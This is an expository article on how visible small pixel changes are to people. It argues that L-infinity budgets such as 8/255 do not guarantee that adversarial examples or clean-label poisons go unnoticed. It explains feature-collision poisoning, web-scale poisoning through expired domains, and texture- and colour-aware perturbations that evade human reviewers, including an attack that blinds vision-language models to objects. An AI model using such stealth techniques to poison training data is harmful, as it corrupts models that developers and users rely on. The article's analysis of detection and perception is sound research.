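# Human perception of small image perturbations and the limits of norm-bounded stealth

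## What a perturbation budget is and what it means to escape notice

Developers train computer-vision models on large collections of images, many of them from the open web. Anyone who gets altered images into such a collection can change how the trained model behaves, provided that nobody removes them first. To keep the alterations from being noticed, researchers who study these attacks mostly cap the change to every pixel at a small fixed number and call the result imperceptible. But the cap only limits how much the pixel values change, and whether a person notices also depends on what they can compare the image with, how long they look and what they are looking for.

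### How to measure a change to an image

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has three numbers that give the strength of its red, green and blue light. Most files store each number in 8 bits, so it can be any whole number from 0 (no light) to 255 (full strength). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Software often divides these numbers by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, which is why papers write a change of one step as 1/255 and eight steps as 8/255, or about 0.031.

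A *perturbation* is the difference, value by value, between an altered image and its original. Here that means 150,528 differences, and anyone who wants to call the perturbation small has to boil them down to a single number first. A function that does this is a norm. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, list three that researchers in this field use. With $x$ for the original, $x'$ for the altered image and $i$ running over all the values:

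$$\|x'-x\|_0 = \text{the number of values } i \text{ for which } x'_i \neq x_i$$

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}$$

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i-x_i|$$

The L0 norm counts the altered values, regardless of how much each one changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so many tiny changes add up. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker under an L-infinity limit may change every value in the image. The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker permits under the chosen norm. Work on poisoned images usually sets the budget in L-infinity, often at 8/255.

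Suppose an attacker spends all of it, moving each of the 150,528 values by exactly eight steps, some up and some down. The L-infinity norm is 8/255 by construction. The L2 norm is 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. Engineers would more likely quote the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the average squared error on a decibel scale where higher means closer to the original:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{\|x'-x\|_2^2}{n}$$

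Here $n$ is the number of values. When every value changes by ε, the average squared error is ε², so for ε = 8 the PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/8), or about 30 dB. Halving the budget adds about 6 dB.

| L-infinity budget | L2 norm if every value moves by the full budget | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 42 dB |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 36 dB |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 30 dB |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 24 dB |

For comparison, lossy compression of 8-bit images typically gives a PSNR between 30 and 50 dB. The rows are worst cases. If each value moved by a random whole number of steps between −8 and +8, the L2 norm would drop to about 7.5 and the PSNR would rise to about 34 dB, under the same 8/255 budget.

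A second perturbation of the same image turns a square of seven by seven pixels in a black area white. This changes 147 values by the full 255 steps, which gives an L2 norm of about 12.1 and a PSNR of about 30 dB, practically the same as for the faint grain spread over the whole picture. The white square's L-infinity norm is about 32 times the budget, while its L0 norm is a thousand times smaller than the grain's. Which change counts as larger therefore depends on the norm, and none of the three norms takes human vision into account.

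The L-infinity limit was originally justified by how images are stored. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to differences below that precision. They meant ε to be small enough for the sensor or file format to discard. In their best-known example, an image of a panda, ε was 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of the image in the network's own scaling. This reasoning stops applying well below 8/255, a change that an 8-bit file stores in full.

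Some recent work does not assume that perturbations within a small norm bound are imperceptible. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, includes versions at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Its documentation acknowledges that an L-infinity bound alone does not measure how much an image is distorted, and does not call any of the three imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) also uses 8/255. By one learned similarity score, its perturbations changed images about as much as a two-pixel crop and resize, and about eleven times as much as a near-lossless JPEG re-encoding. A minority were visible on close inspection, and the paper makes "no claim of invisibility".

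### Attacks that depend on small changes

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered so that a trained model misreads it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after searching for the smallest L2 change that would make a classifier give a wrong answer of their choosing. Against AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two steps out of 255, and it was enough to get unrelated pictures labelled "ostrich". Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough. Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the products. If the average weight has size $m$ and each of $n$ values shifts by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε$mn$. The effect therefore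 grows with the number of values, while the L-infinity norm stays at ε. The weakness remains after a decade of attempted defences, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats it as typical of convolutional networks, one of the main families of image models.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, during training. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The image that the model later gets wrong can be unaltered, so the attacker doesn't need access to it. Getting material into the training data may be cheap. *SAGE* (2026) recounts a finding that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections that index images on the web, by buying expired domains that the collections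 still pointed to. In a collection of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images.

Training images usually come with a label ("frog") or a caption, and the crudest poisoning attack supplies a wrong one. A reviewer who compares the picture with the label will catch that. A *clean-label* poison is a poisoned image whose label or caption still matches what a person sees in it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) contrasts it with "dirty-label" attacks, in which the attacker chooses the label. NIST defines clean-label attacks as those in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) noted in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that this lets an attacker leave a picture on the web, wait for a scraping program to collect it, and let an honest annotator label it correctly.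 According to *SAGE*, such a poison survives inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. "Clean" describes only the label, so a poisoned picture of a frog under obvious coloured noise is still a clean-label poison if it is labelled "frog".

How can a correctly labelled picture teach a model anything false? The usual method is *feature collision*. A neural network turns pixel values, layer by layer, into an internal representation, a list of numbers called features, in which images with similar content normally end up close together. The attacker picks a base image, say a frog, and a target, say an airplane, and alters the frog until its features match those of the airplane while its pixels still show a frog. Training then pushes the model to call that spot in feature space "frog", and the real airplane, which sits in the same spot, gets the same name. Xu, Yao and colleagues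 (2024), in *Shadowcast*, an attack on models that answer in text about images, write the objective in one line. Renamed to fit the frog and the airplane, it is:

$$\min_{x_p}\ \|F(x_p)-F(x_t)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p-x_b\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $F$ turns an image into its features, $x_b$ is the base, $x_t$ the target and $x_p$ the poison. The attacker brings the poison's features as close as possible to the target's without changing any pixel value of the base by more than ε.

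Shafahi and colleagues had first used a penalty on squared pixel distance from the base image instead of a hard limit. They tuned its weight until the picture looked realistic enough to fool "an unsuspecting human observer". This choice affects visibility because a penalty rewards the attacker for staying closer to the base but doesn't cap the change. A hard limit does cap it, but offers no reward for a smaller change, so the attacker has every reason to use the whole allowance.

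The method can succeed with a very small perturbation budget when the victim retrains only the last layer of an existing network. In a test that sorted dogs from fish, Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, each with one poisoned image among about 1,800 clean ones, and it always succeeded. They got the same result with an L-infinity limit of 2/255. The attack was much harder when they retrained the whole network on smaller images, with 50 poisoned images giving success rates of up to 60%.

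### Four questions inside one word

Szegedy and colleagues called their perturbations "hardly perceptible" in the abstract, "imperceptible" in the introduction and "visually hard to distinguish" in the results. These claims differ in strength, but the evidence offered for all three was a set of printed examples. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) imposes an L-infinity limit "to preserve imperceptibility", which assumes that such a limit keeps changes imperceptible. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that used pixel norms in their attacks. A fifth of those assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used them because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification. Surveys such as *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) define imperceptibility as the difficulty humans have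 in detecting a perturbation, but don't specify what the humans are shown. The word covers at least four different questions.

**Can a person tell the image from its original, side by side?** This is the hardest test for an attacker, since the observer can look back and forth for any difference. *IAP* (2025), which describes an attack confined to a small patch of the image, ran a version of this test in which 28 people saw pairs of an altered and a clean picture and had to say which was which. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS belong here too, because they all score an image by comparing it with its original.

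**Can a person tell that someone altered the image, without seeing the original?** The observer has only a general sense of what photographs look like, and many unaltered photographs are grainy or badly compressed. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people to judge single images as perturbed or not. Participants first saw one clean example and one "highly perturbed" example with a budget of 8/255, the same budget at which Xu and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible. The two descriptions may both be fair, since the participants had just learned what to look for, but a reader can't tell from the budget alone which situation it refers to.

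Strictly, a clean-label attack only needs people to still name the image's content correctly. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) argues that a human labeller will give a poison the same label as its base image if the two are close in pixel values. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) likewise says that the limit on the perturbation keeps the poison frogs looking like frogs. This requirement is easy to meet, because people can recognise frogs through fog, heavy compression and bad printing.

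**Would a person find the image suspicious enough to remove?** This depends only partly on whether the change is visible. An observer may see a defect clearly and attribute it to a cheap camera, or may see nothing wrong with the pixels but become suspicious because of an odd caption. The answer also depends on the other images under review and on what the person expects an attack to look like.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made most of these distinctions early on in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They separated perturbations that nobody can distinguish from the starting image, perturbations that preserve the content, and inputs that merely arouse no suspicion. To illustrate preserved content, they described an illegal stream of a boxing match, whose viewers will tolerate clumsy cropping as long as they can follow the fight. For inputs that arouse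 no suspicion, they imagined people in disguise walking past security guards who have never seen their real faces. They had no separate category for alterations that people cannot spot without the original. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need full indistinguishability and found no compelling case, only cases where being harder to spot would help. They were writing about attacks on finished models, so their conclusion does not automatically apply to poisoning, but the reasoning seems to fit because poisoners also need to get past the people who are actually there.

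If nobody can tell a poison from its original side by side, then under the same viewing conditions nobody will spot the alteration without the original, the content will read the same, and the poison will look no more suspicious than the original did. None of these implications holds in reverse. An altered picture can be told apart from its original in every side-by-side comparison and still go unnoticed by everyone who sees it alone, and a picture that everyone correctly calls a frog may be visibly covered in noise. The result also depends on the observer. *SoK* (2024), which formalises the categories of Gilmer and colleagues, defines indistinguishability relative to a particular "distinguisher", a rule that sorts inputs into two groups. Gilmer and colleagues add that, for human observers, the outcome depends on how much time they have and whether they are motivated to find differences.

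A person reviewing a scraped dataset sees each image with its label or caption, but normally not the original, which stays with the attacker. Participants in Sen and colleagues' experiment could always go back to the unaltered picture, which Sen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Without the original, a reviewer usually checks whether the content matches the label and whether anything looks wrong enough to justify removing the image. Reviewers check for altered pixels only if they have instructions to do so, and then it helps a great deal to know what the traces look like. Shafahi and colleagues assume a reviewer who labels each example "as it appears to the eye", yet they present visual evidence that the poisons are indistinguishable from the base image. That is a stronger claim than their attack needs, since their reviewer would not be checking whether an image differs from its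 original.

If the attacker started from a picture that was already public, a reviewer who finds the earlier copy can compare the two side by side. If neither file has been resized or recompressed, subtracting one from the other reveals even a change of 1/255, whether or not a person could see it.

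## Why small pixel changes are hard to see, and why norms predict it poorly

A computer can compare two image files by subtracting their stored numbers, but a person sees only the light that a screen produces from those numbers, against whatever else the picture shows in the same place. Vision scientists have measured how large a difference in light must be for people to notice it, so we can roughly predict when a perturbation of 8/255 will be visible.

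### From pixel steps to contrast

People notice differences in light relative to the light already there. According to Weber's law, the smallest increase a person can detect is roughly a fixed fraction of the existing brightness, which is why a candle stands out in a dark room and disappears in sunshine. For striped patterns, Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, defined contrast as the difference between the lightest and darkest parts divided by twice the mean. For an even pattern that is:

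$$C = \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}+L_{\min}}$$

Here $L$ is luminance, the amount of light coming from the surface. Pixel values are not proportional to luminance. A typical Windows screen raises the value to the power of 2.2, a figure known as the screen's gamma. Take a mid-grey area at level 128 and a perturbation that swings eight steps up and eight steps down:

$$L_{136} = (136/255)^{2.2} \approx 0.251, \qquad L_{120} = (120/255)^{2.2} \approx 0.190, \qquad C \approx 0.14$$

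A change of eight steps, or 3% of the value range, becomes a luminance contrast of about 14%. The same change gives about 7% near white (level 240) and, in theory, 51% in deep shadow (level 32). The actual shadow contrast is lower in a lit room, because light reflecting off the screen washes out dark areas.

Campbell and Robson, acting as their own subjects, viewed striped patterns on a bright screen and adjusted the contrast until the stripes were barely detectable. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by this threshold. At the best stripe width, their plotted sensitivities lie between 100 and 1,000, so the threshold is between 0.1% and 1%. For plain spots of light in good illumination, a classic figure for the threshold is about 0.3%. A 14% contrast is at least 14 times the threshold and possibly more than 40 times, so a change of 8/255 is not in itself too small for people to see.

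Even a change of a single step in pixel value may be visible. A swing of one step either side of mid-grey has a contrast of about 1.7%. *Light Scattering by Vitreous of Humans With Vision Degrading Myodesopsia From Floaters*, a study of eye patients, notes that normal contrast sensitivity is typically finer than the 256 levels of an 8-bit screen, so its test software has to mix neighbouring pixels to produce faint enough shades.

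These laboratory thresholds were measured under favorable conditions. Campbell and Robson knew which pattern to expect and where, they wore corrective lenses for the viewing distance, and the stripes came and went every two seconds, which makes faint patterns easier to see. Someone glancing at an unfamiliar photograph will need more contrast. Still, a factor of 14 is a large margin, so if perturbations of 8/255 often go unnoticed, the explanation must be mostly their pattern and surroundings.

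### Fine and coarse patterns

Vision scientists measure the fineness of a pattern in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field. One degree is about the width of a little fingernail at arm's length. The *contrast sensitivity function* describes how sensitivity to contrast varies with fineness. Campbell and Robson found that sensitivity peaks at 4 cycles per degree. *Beauty and the beholder*, a study of visual preference, reports that individual peaks range from 2 to 6, and that sensitivity drops sharply for finer patterns and more gently for coarser ones. People can't see patterns finer than about 60 cycles per degree.

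The curve also changes with viewing conditions. When Campbell and Robson cut the screen's brightness to a ten-thousandth, sensitivity fell and shifted towards coarser patterns. Thresholds rose when fewer than four stripes were visible. People also can't easily read their own curve off a picture. In *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity*, Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) had 170 people trace the edge of visibility on a well-known chart of stripes, and the traced edge did not match the curve measured by a proper test.

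Applying this to pixels requires the screen's pixel density and the viewing distance. *Feasibility of a Web-Based Survey of Hallucinations and Assessment of Visual Function* assumes 44 pixels per centimetre and a typical viewing distance of 56 centimetres, which gives about 43 pixels per degree. At that density, a pattern that repeats every 11 pixels is at the peak of the curve. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel has about 21 cycles per degree along a row, where sensitivity has fallen far below its peak.

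Real perturbations mix coarse and fine detail, and Campbell and Robson's work covers such mixtures too. Any pattern is a sum of smooth waves. A grating with hard-edged bars consists of a smooth wave of the same width plus weaker, finer waves that sharpen the edges. Campbell and Robson compared hard-edged with smooth gratings and found that people could tell them apart only once the first of the finer waves reached its own threshold. At 8 cycles per degree, this took about 40 times the contrast needed to see the grating at all. The visual system apparently handles coarse and fine components separately, each with its own threshold.

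Pixel norms do not distinguish fine patterns from coarse ones. Quan (2020), in *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, points out that, by Parseval's theorem, the L2 norm of a perturbation is the combined strength of its component waves, all weighted equally. A component at 4 cycles per degree thus counts as much as an equally strong one at 40. The L-infinity norm does not measure fineness either.

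### Texture, colour and attention

On a busy background, a pattern that is plainly visible alone can become undetectable if the background contains a similar pattern. This effect is called *masking*. *Pattern Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter, explains it with an experiment by Legge and Foley (1980). Observers had to distinguish a striped pattern, the mask, from the same mask with a second set of stripes added at 2 cycles per degree. With a strong mask, the added stripes needed more contrast to be detected. Masking was still considerable when one set of stripes was twice as fine as the other, and other experiments found it weaker when one set was three times as fine. When the two sets ran in very different directions, the added stripes were easy to see.

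Grass has blades, clumps and shadows of many sizes and directions, so its texture will mask most perturbations. A clear sky has almost nothing to mask them. In Legge and Foley's data, a very faint mask made the added pattern *easier* to detect. The faint grain of a real sky photograph might also make perturbations slightly easier to see, but this is a guess.

People are most sensitive to stripes that vary in lightness when the stripes are of medium width. For stripes that vary only in colour, either red-green or yellow-violet, *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels* reports the highest sensitivity for the widest stripes in its initial tests. So fine coloured speckle should be harder to see than fine grey speckle, provided the red, green and blue changes roughly cancel out in brightness.

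*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) adds random noise of up to 15 steps to a small patch of vivid green, with red at 15, green at 240 and blue at 15. The same noise is visible in the green channel but not in the blue channel. The example is favourable because the screen's blue light is almost off at those levels, since even 30 out of 255 gives less than 1% of its full output. Yet the two perturbations have the same size under all three norms.

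Zhao and colleagues measure perceived colour differences with CIEDE2000, an international standard formula that combines differences in lightness, colour strength and hue, with weights fitted to large human studies. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the usual interpretation: a difference below 1 is imperceptible, 1 to 2 is visible on close examination, and 2 to 10 is visible at a glance. Making mid-grey eight steps lighter or darker gives a difference of about 3. The formula applies to patches of colour large enough to compare, so the result agrees with the 14% calculation but, like that calculation, does not account for how fine the pattern of changes is.

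Finally, people see fine detail only where they look. The fovea, the central part of the retina with the densest receptors, covers about two degrees of the visual field. On the screen above, even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels is about five degrees wide, so much of it falls outside the fovea at any moment. Viewers have the best chance of finding a faint flaw when they look directly at it, but they mostly look at the subject of a photograph rather than the corners of its background.

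*Change blindness* is a failure of comparison. In the usual demonstration, a photograph and an altered copy alternate with a brief blank screen between them, and people may search for many seconds before they notice that a large object has vanished. Without the blank, the change causes a flicker that immediately draws the eye. In both cases, the contrast of the change is far above the detection threshold. Change blindness matters in side-by-side tests because observers have to remember details from one picture while looking at the other, and can miss a change that flipping quickly between the two files would reveal. It matters less for someone who has only the altered image.

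### Three patterns of the same size

Consider three perturbations with the same L-infinity norm of 8/255. The first adds eight steps to every value. The second is a checkerboard that adds and subtracts eight steps from pixel to pixel. The third is a smooth bright blotch about 40 pixels across, eight steps high in the middle and fading to nothing at its rim. On a mid-toned picture at normal size, the results above lead to these predictions:

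| Perturbation | Clear sky | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | Unnoticed without the original | Unnoticed without the original |
| Pixel-fine checkerboard | At or near the limit of visibility | Invisible |
| Smooth blotch | Visible as a smudge | Mostly hidden |

The uniform shift makes mid-grey about 14% brighter, a difference anyone would see if the altered and original skies were placed edge to edge. But the shift adds no edge or pattern, and a viewer without the original can't know how bright its sky was.

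The checkerboard has the full 14% contrast, but its component waves run diagonally at about 30 cycles per degree, where people need far more contrast than at the frequency they see best. Someone with sharp eyes and a bright screen might just make out a faint mesh in the sky, but masking would hide it in the grass.

The blotch is about one degree wide. *Edges and gradients in lightness illusions* places smooth gradients below the eye's most sensitive range, which helps the attacker a little, and a wider blotch with a softer rim would be harder to see. At this size, though, the centre differs from its surroundings by about 7%, and the sky has no texture to mask it. Grass hides the blotch less reliably than it hides the checkerboard, because single blades are too fine to mask the blotch well. The masking has to come from clumps and shadows of similar size to the blotch, so it might show as a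 pale patch on an evenly mown lawn.

The norms are a poor guide to how visible these three changes are. The uniform shift and the checkerboard are the same size under all of them. The blotch is the easiest of the three to spot in a sky, yet it has the smallest L2 norm, below 2 compared with 12.2 for the other two.

Resizing the picture or changing the viewing conditions also changes the predictions. If a reviewer enlarges the picture to 400%, the checkerboard drops to about 5 cycles per degree along a row, near the peak of the curve, and becomes easy to see in the sky. If software shrinks the picture to half size by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels, each block contains two raised and two lowered values, so the checkerboard cancels out exactly, while the uniform shift and the blotch remain. Viewing the picture from further away or on a phone with smaller pixels has a similar effect to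 shrinking it, because everything in it looks finer.

JPEG compression works on the same principle as these predictions. It breaks the picture into component waves and rounds the fine ones more coarsely, because people notice their loss least. Quan cites a tenfold reduction in file size with little perceptible loss. JPEG tends to weaken fine speckle and keep blotches, though heavy compression also adds blocks and ripples. Zhao and colleagues tested whether their attack still worked after JPEG compression, but they didn't measure what people could see.

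### Limits that vary across the image

If visibility depends on the surroundings, a single limit for the whole picture is too generous in some places and too strict in others. Models of the *just-noticeable difference* replace it with a separate limit for each position:

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad |x'_i - x_i| \le t_i(x)$$

The threshold $t_i(x)$ depends on the original image around position $i$. It is high where strong texture masks changes and low in smooth areas, and it can also vary with local brightness. Several attacks instead penalize changes more heavily where they are easier to see, without setting a fixed limit.

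Quan's attack uses a filter to measure rapid local variation. Areas with little variation count as smooth. Areas with a lot count as texture if the variation fills the neighbourhood and as edges if it is sparse. The attack multiplies each pixel change by 1 in smooth areas, 0.5 in texture and 0.3 at edges, then minimises the sum of the squares. A change in a smooth area therefore adds four times as much to this sum as the same change in texture, and about eleven times as much as at an edge. Quan showed 21 volunteers 20 original pictures, each with one version from this attack and one from an attack that minimised plain L2 distance. In 52% of the 420 answers, the volunteers judged the weighted version closer to the original. They chose the plain version in 17% and could not decide in 31%. The volunteers clearly favoured the weighted version, but they could have done so even if both versions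 looked visibly damaged.

C&W is an established attack that looks for a small L2 change that fools a classifier. Zhao and colleagues modified it to minimise accumulated CIEDE2000 colour difference instead, and also built a faster variant, PerC-AL. The table gives their averages over 1,000 photographs for four attacks, including I-FGSM, an older method that keeps the L-infinity norm small. Each attack had to produce a particular wrong label, and all four always succeeded.

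| Attack | What it keeps small | L-infinity norm, in steps of 255 | L2 norm | Accumulated colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | L-infinity | 1.6 | 2.51 | 318 |
| C&W | L2 | 8.5 | 0.92 | 114 |
| PerC-C&W | Colour difference | 15.6 | 1.22 | 68 |
| PerC-AL | Colour difference | 17.0 | 1.13 | 57 |

Ranking the attacks by L-infinity norm gives the exact reverse of ranking them by colour difference. This is partly circular, since the last two attacks minimise colour difference. That doesn't apply to the first two, where the attack with the smaller L-infinity norm has nearly three times the colour difference because it changes nearly every pixel a little. Zhao and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and showed examples, but ran no test with viewers.

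They also added a texture weight, computed from the variation within each three-by-three-pixel square, which moved changes from smooth regions to textured ones. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) combines the same two ideas, sparing smooth areas and measuring change in a colour space designed to match perceived differences. But Zhao and colleagues concede that their perturbations, like conventional ones, do poorly in smooth areas of weak colour. Such areas are common in photographs, and include overcast skies, concrete and white walls.

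*VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) altered photographs so that a vision-language model would fail to notice a chosen object. In its examples, which were made without a fixed perturbation budget, the changes were easier to see in uniform regions than in textured ones. Adding a budget did not always keep the images closer to the originals. Against one model, BLIP2-T5, the average SSIM (higher means closer to the original) was 0.89 with no limit and 0.80 with a limit of 0.2 (51/255). A tighter limit of 20/255 raised it to 0.94, but the model then detected the object in 31% of cases instead of 6%.

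Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute to texture the improvement in the picture when the limit is removed. They argue that the right budget differs from region to region, and that a single high budget allows changes that stand out in flat areas. This fits the masking results, but the scores they report cover whole images and don't isolate flat regions, so the way the search for a perturbation proceeds under a limit could also contribute.

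### Shifts and rotations

Norms can also be large for changes that people hardly notice. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the right replaces every value with its left-hand neighbour's. In a detailed picture, this changes nearly every value, and along a sharp border between black and white the change is the full 255 steps. If neighbouring values typically differ by 20 steps, the L2 norm of the change is about 30, two and a half times the most that a budget of 8/255 allows. In a checkerboard of black and white pixels, a one-pixel shift produces the largest perturbation possible, because every black pixel turns white and every white one black, but the result still looks like the same checkerboard.

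A rotation of half a degree moves the corners of a 224-pixel image by about 1.4 pixels and has a similar effect on the norms. Someone who sees only the rotated picture has no reason to suspect a change, unless perhaps it has a very straight horizon. The two versions look alike even side by side, though flipping between them without a gap would show a small jump. Two groups, Sharif and colleagues and Sen and colleagues, tested the mismatch between norms and perception on human observers. An attacker has few shifts and rotations to choose from, and Zhao and colleagues consider such transformations weak for that reason.

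Norm limits were not necessarily meant to model eyesight. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes them as the rules of a research game. A suitable limit lets a researcher assume that an altered image keeps the original's correct label, without asking a person to check. For that purpose, ε should be as *large* as possible without changing what the picture shows, and Goodfellow calls it a "common misconception" that the change is meant to be imperceptible.

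The choice of norm matters even when the goal is only to preserve an image's label. In Goodfellow's example with handwritten digits, the L2 distance between a certain 4 and a 9 is 2.83, while the distance between a 4 and a noisy copy of itself is 4.8. Under the L-infinity norm, the noisy copy is correctly closer, at 0.3, than the nearest digit of another kind, which is at least 0.76 away. This is because an L-infinity bound stops an attacker from concentrating the change on the few pixels that turn one digit into another. But the noise in that copy is still easy to see, since it is up to 30% of the full brightness range, nearly ten times 8/255.

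## Experiments that test whether pixel norms match human judgement

The predictions for sky and grass come from experiments with stripes and patches of light. Two groups of researchers have tested pixel norms more directly, by showing people altered pictures. Sen and colleagues measured how far a picture has to change before people notice. In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured whether people can still name what an altered picture shows.

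### A test that works without knowing the threshold

The L2 and L-infinity norms belong to one family, the p-norms:

$$\|x'-x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x'_i-x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the norm is the sum of all the changes. As $p$ rises, large changes count for more relative to small ones, and at infinity only the largest counts. Anyone who treats a norm limit as a guarantee of stealth assumes that, for some $p$, every picture has a threshold distance below which people see no difference from the original and above which they do.

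Nobody knows that threshold, and it may vary from picture to picture, so Sen and colleagues tested a consequence of the assumption instead. Suppose a participant changes one original picture in several different ways, stopping each time at the *just-noticeable difference*, the smallest change they report seeing. If a given p-norm matches human judgement, all the resulting pictures must be the same distance from the original under that norm. If some are much further away than others, the norm is wrong, whatever the threshold is.

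This still leaves infinitely many values of $p$. Sen and colleagues dealt with all of them at once by changing a chosen set of $s$ values by the same number of steps, $a$. The formula then shrinks to:

$$\|x'-x\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Two perturbations of this kind that change the same number of values by the same number of steps are the same size under every p-norm. So if people notice one after fewer steps than the other, no choice of $p$ can match human judgement.

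Sen and colleagues took photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, all familiar from earlier papers, at 299 by 299 pixels and changed each in ten ways. Eight of the methods altered 1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 values, in red only or in all three colours, with the changes in scattered dots, in a central rectangle or around the animal's eyes. These methods raised values below 128 and lowered the others, which kept them all within the valid range. The other two methods were based on perturbations computed against the image classifier Inception V3. One used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack by Goodfellow and colleagues that changes almost every value by the same amount. The other used projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds up a perturbation in many small steps.

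Sixty-eight crowd workers pressed an arrow key to strengthen each perturbation one step at a time, and submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different from the original. They could go back, and for the eight hand-made perturbations they could give up if they saw no difference after 128 steps. Four extra pictures suddenly became very noisy at step 20. Sen and colleagues dropped everyone who submitted even one of these before step 18 or after step 22, which left 42 participants.

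### Same norm, different visibility

In the cat image, participants needed a median of 62 steps to notice 288 altered red values when these were scattered across the image, but only 37 when they were around the eyes. In the panda image, participants needed 57.5 steps to notice changes to the red values of 288 pixels, but only 31 when all three colour values of 96 pixels were altered, which is also 288 values. Each of these comparisons rules out every p-norm as a match for human judgement.

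Every p-norm with a finite $p$ above 0 also implies that people should need fewer steps when more values change. The results mostly fit this prediction, but on the panda image people needed 6 steps for a square of 101 by 101 pixels and 9.5 for the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suspect that the panda's black and white fur made the edge of the square stand out. A change to the whole picture has no such edge, which probably also made it harder to notice.

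The common norms also failed individually. Under L-infinity, an 8-by-12-pixel box and the 101-pixel square should become noticeable at the same step, but the medians for the cat image were 35 and 12. This pair alone would not refute every norm, since the two distances match at a $p$ of about 4.4. L2 failed on the macaw image, where the just-noticeable distance, in units of one step, was about 1,049 for the PGD perturbation and 4,402 for a change to the whole picture. L0 also fails, because whether people noticed a given set of altered values depended on how much those values changed. Structural similarity, earth mover's distance and network features did not fit the data any better.

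*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a version with a revised analysis of the same experiment, compares two of the thresholds with the usual limit of 8/255. Participants noticed the FGSM perturbation of the panda at 4/255, half the limit. They did not notice the small box on the cat until 35/255, but Inception V3 already classified the cat as a lynx at 20/255, so the limit excludes a perturbation that fooled the classifier without being noticed by people.

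### Why the 3-norm came closest

In their first comparison, Sen and colleagues divided each just-noticeable distance by the norm of the original photograph and looked for the measure with the smallest standard deviation. The 3-norm fitted best. The reason is easiest to see from the panda medians in the two papers. In the table, the threshold in steps is also the L-infinity norm. The other distances follow from the formula above, except for FGSM, where they are approximate.

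| Change to the panda | Values altered | Threshold in steps | 1-norm | 2-norm | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered dots, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |
| Scattered dots, all colours | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| Square of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |
| FGSM | nearly all | 4 | 1,068,581 | 2,060 | 257 |
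| **Largest divided by smallest** | | **14** | **285** | **9.4** | **3.3** |

People need fewer steps when more values change, but the effect is weak. Between the dots in all colours and the whole picture, the number of altered values rises 931-fold, but the threshold falls only to about a third. The 1-norm gives the number of values far too much weight, and the L-infinity norm gives it none. The 3-norm falls in between because it grows only with the cube root of that number. The exact value of $p$ matters little, and $p = 4$ would do slightly better on these five rows, with a ratio of 3.0.

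The last two rows also show why no $p$ can fit well. Both perturbations change nearly every value, yet participants noticed the FGSM grain at less than half the strength of the smoother change to the whole picture.

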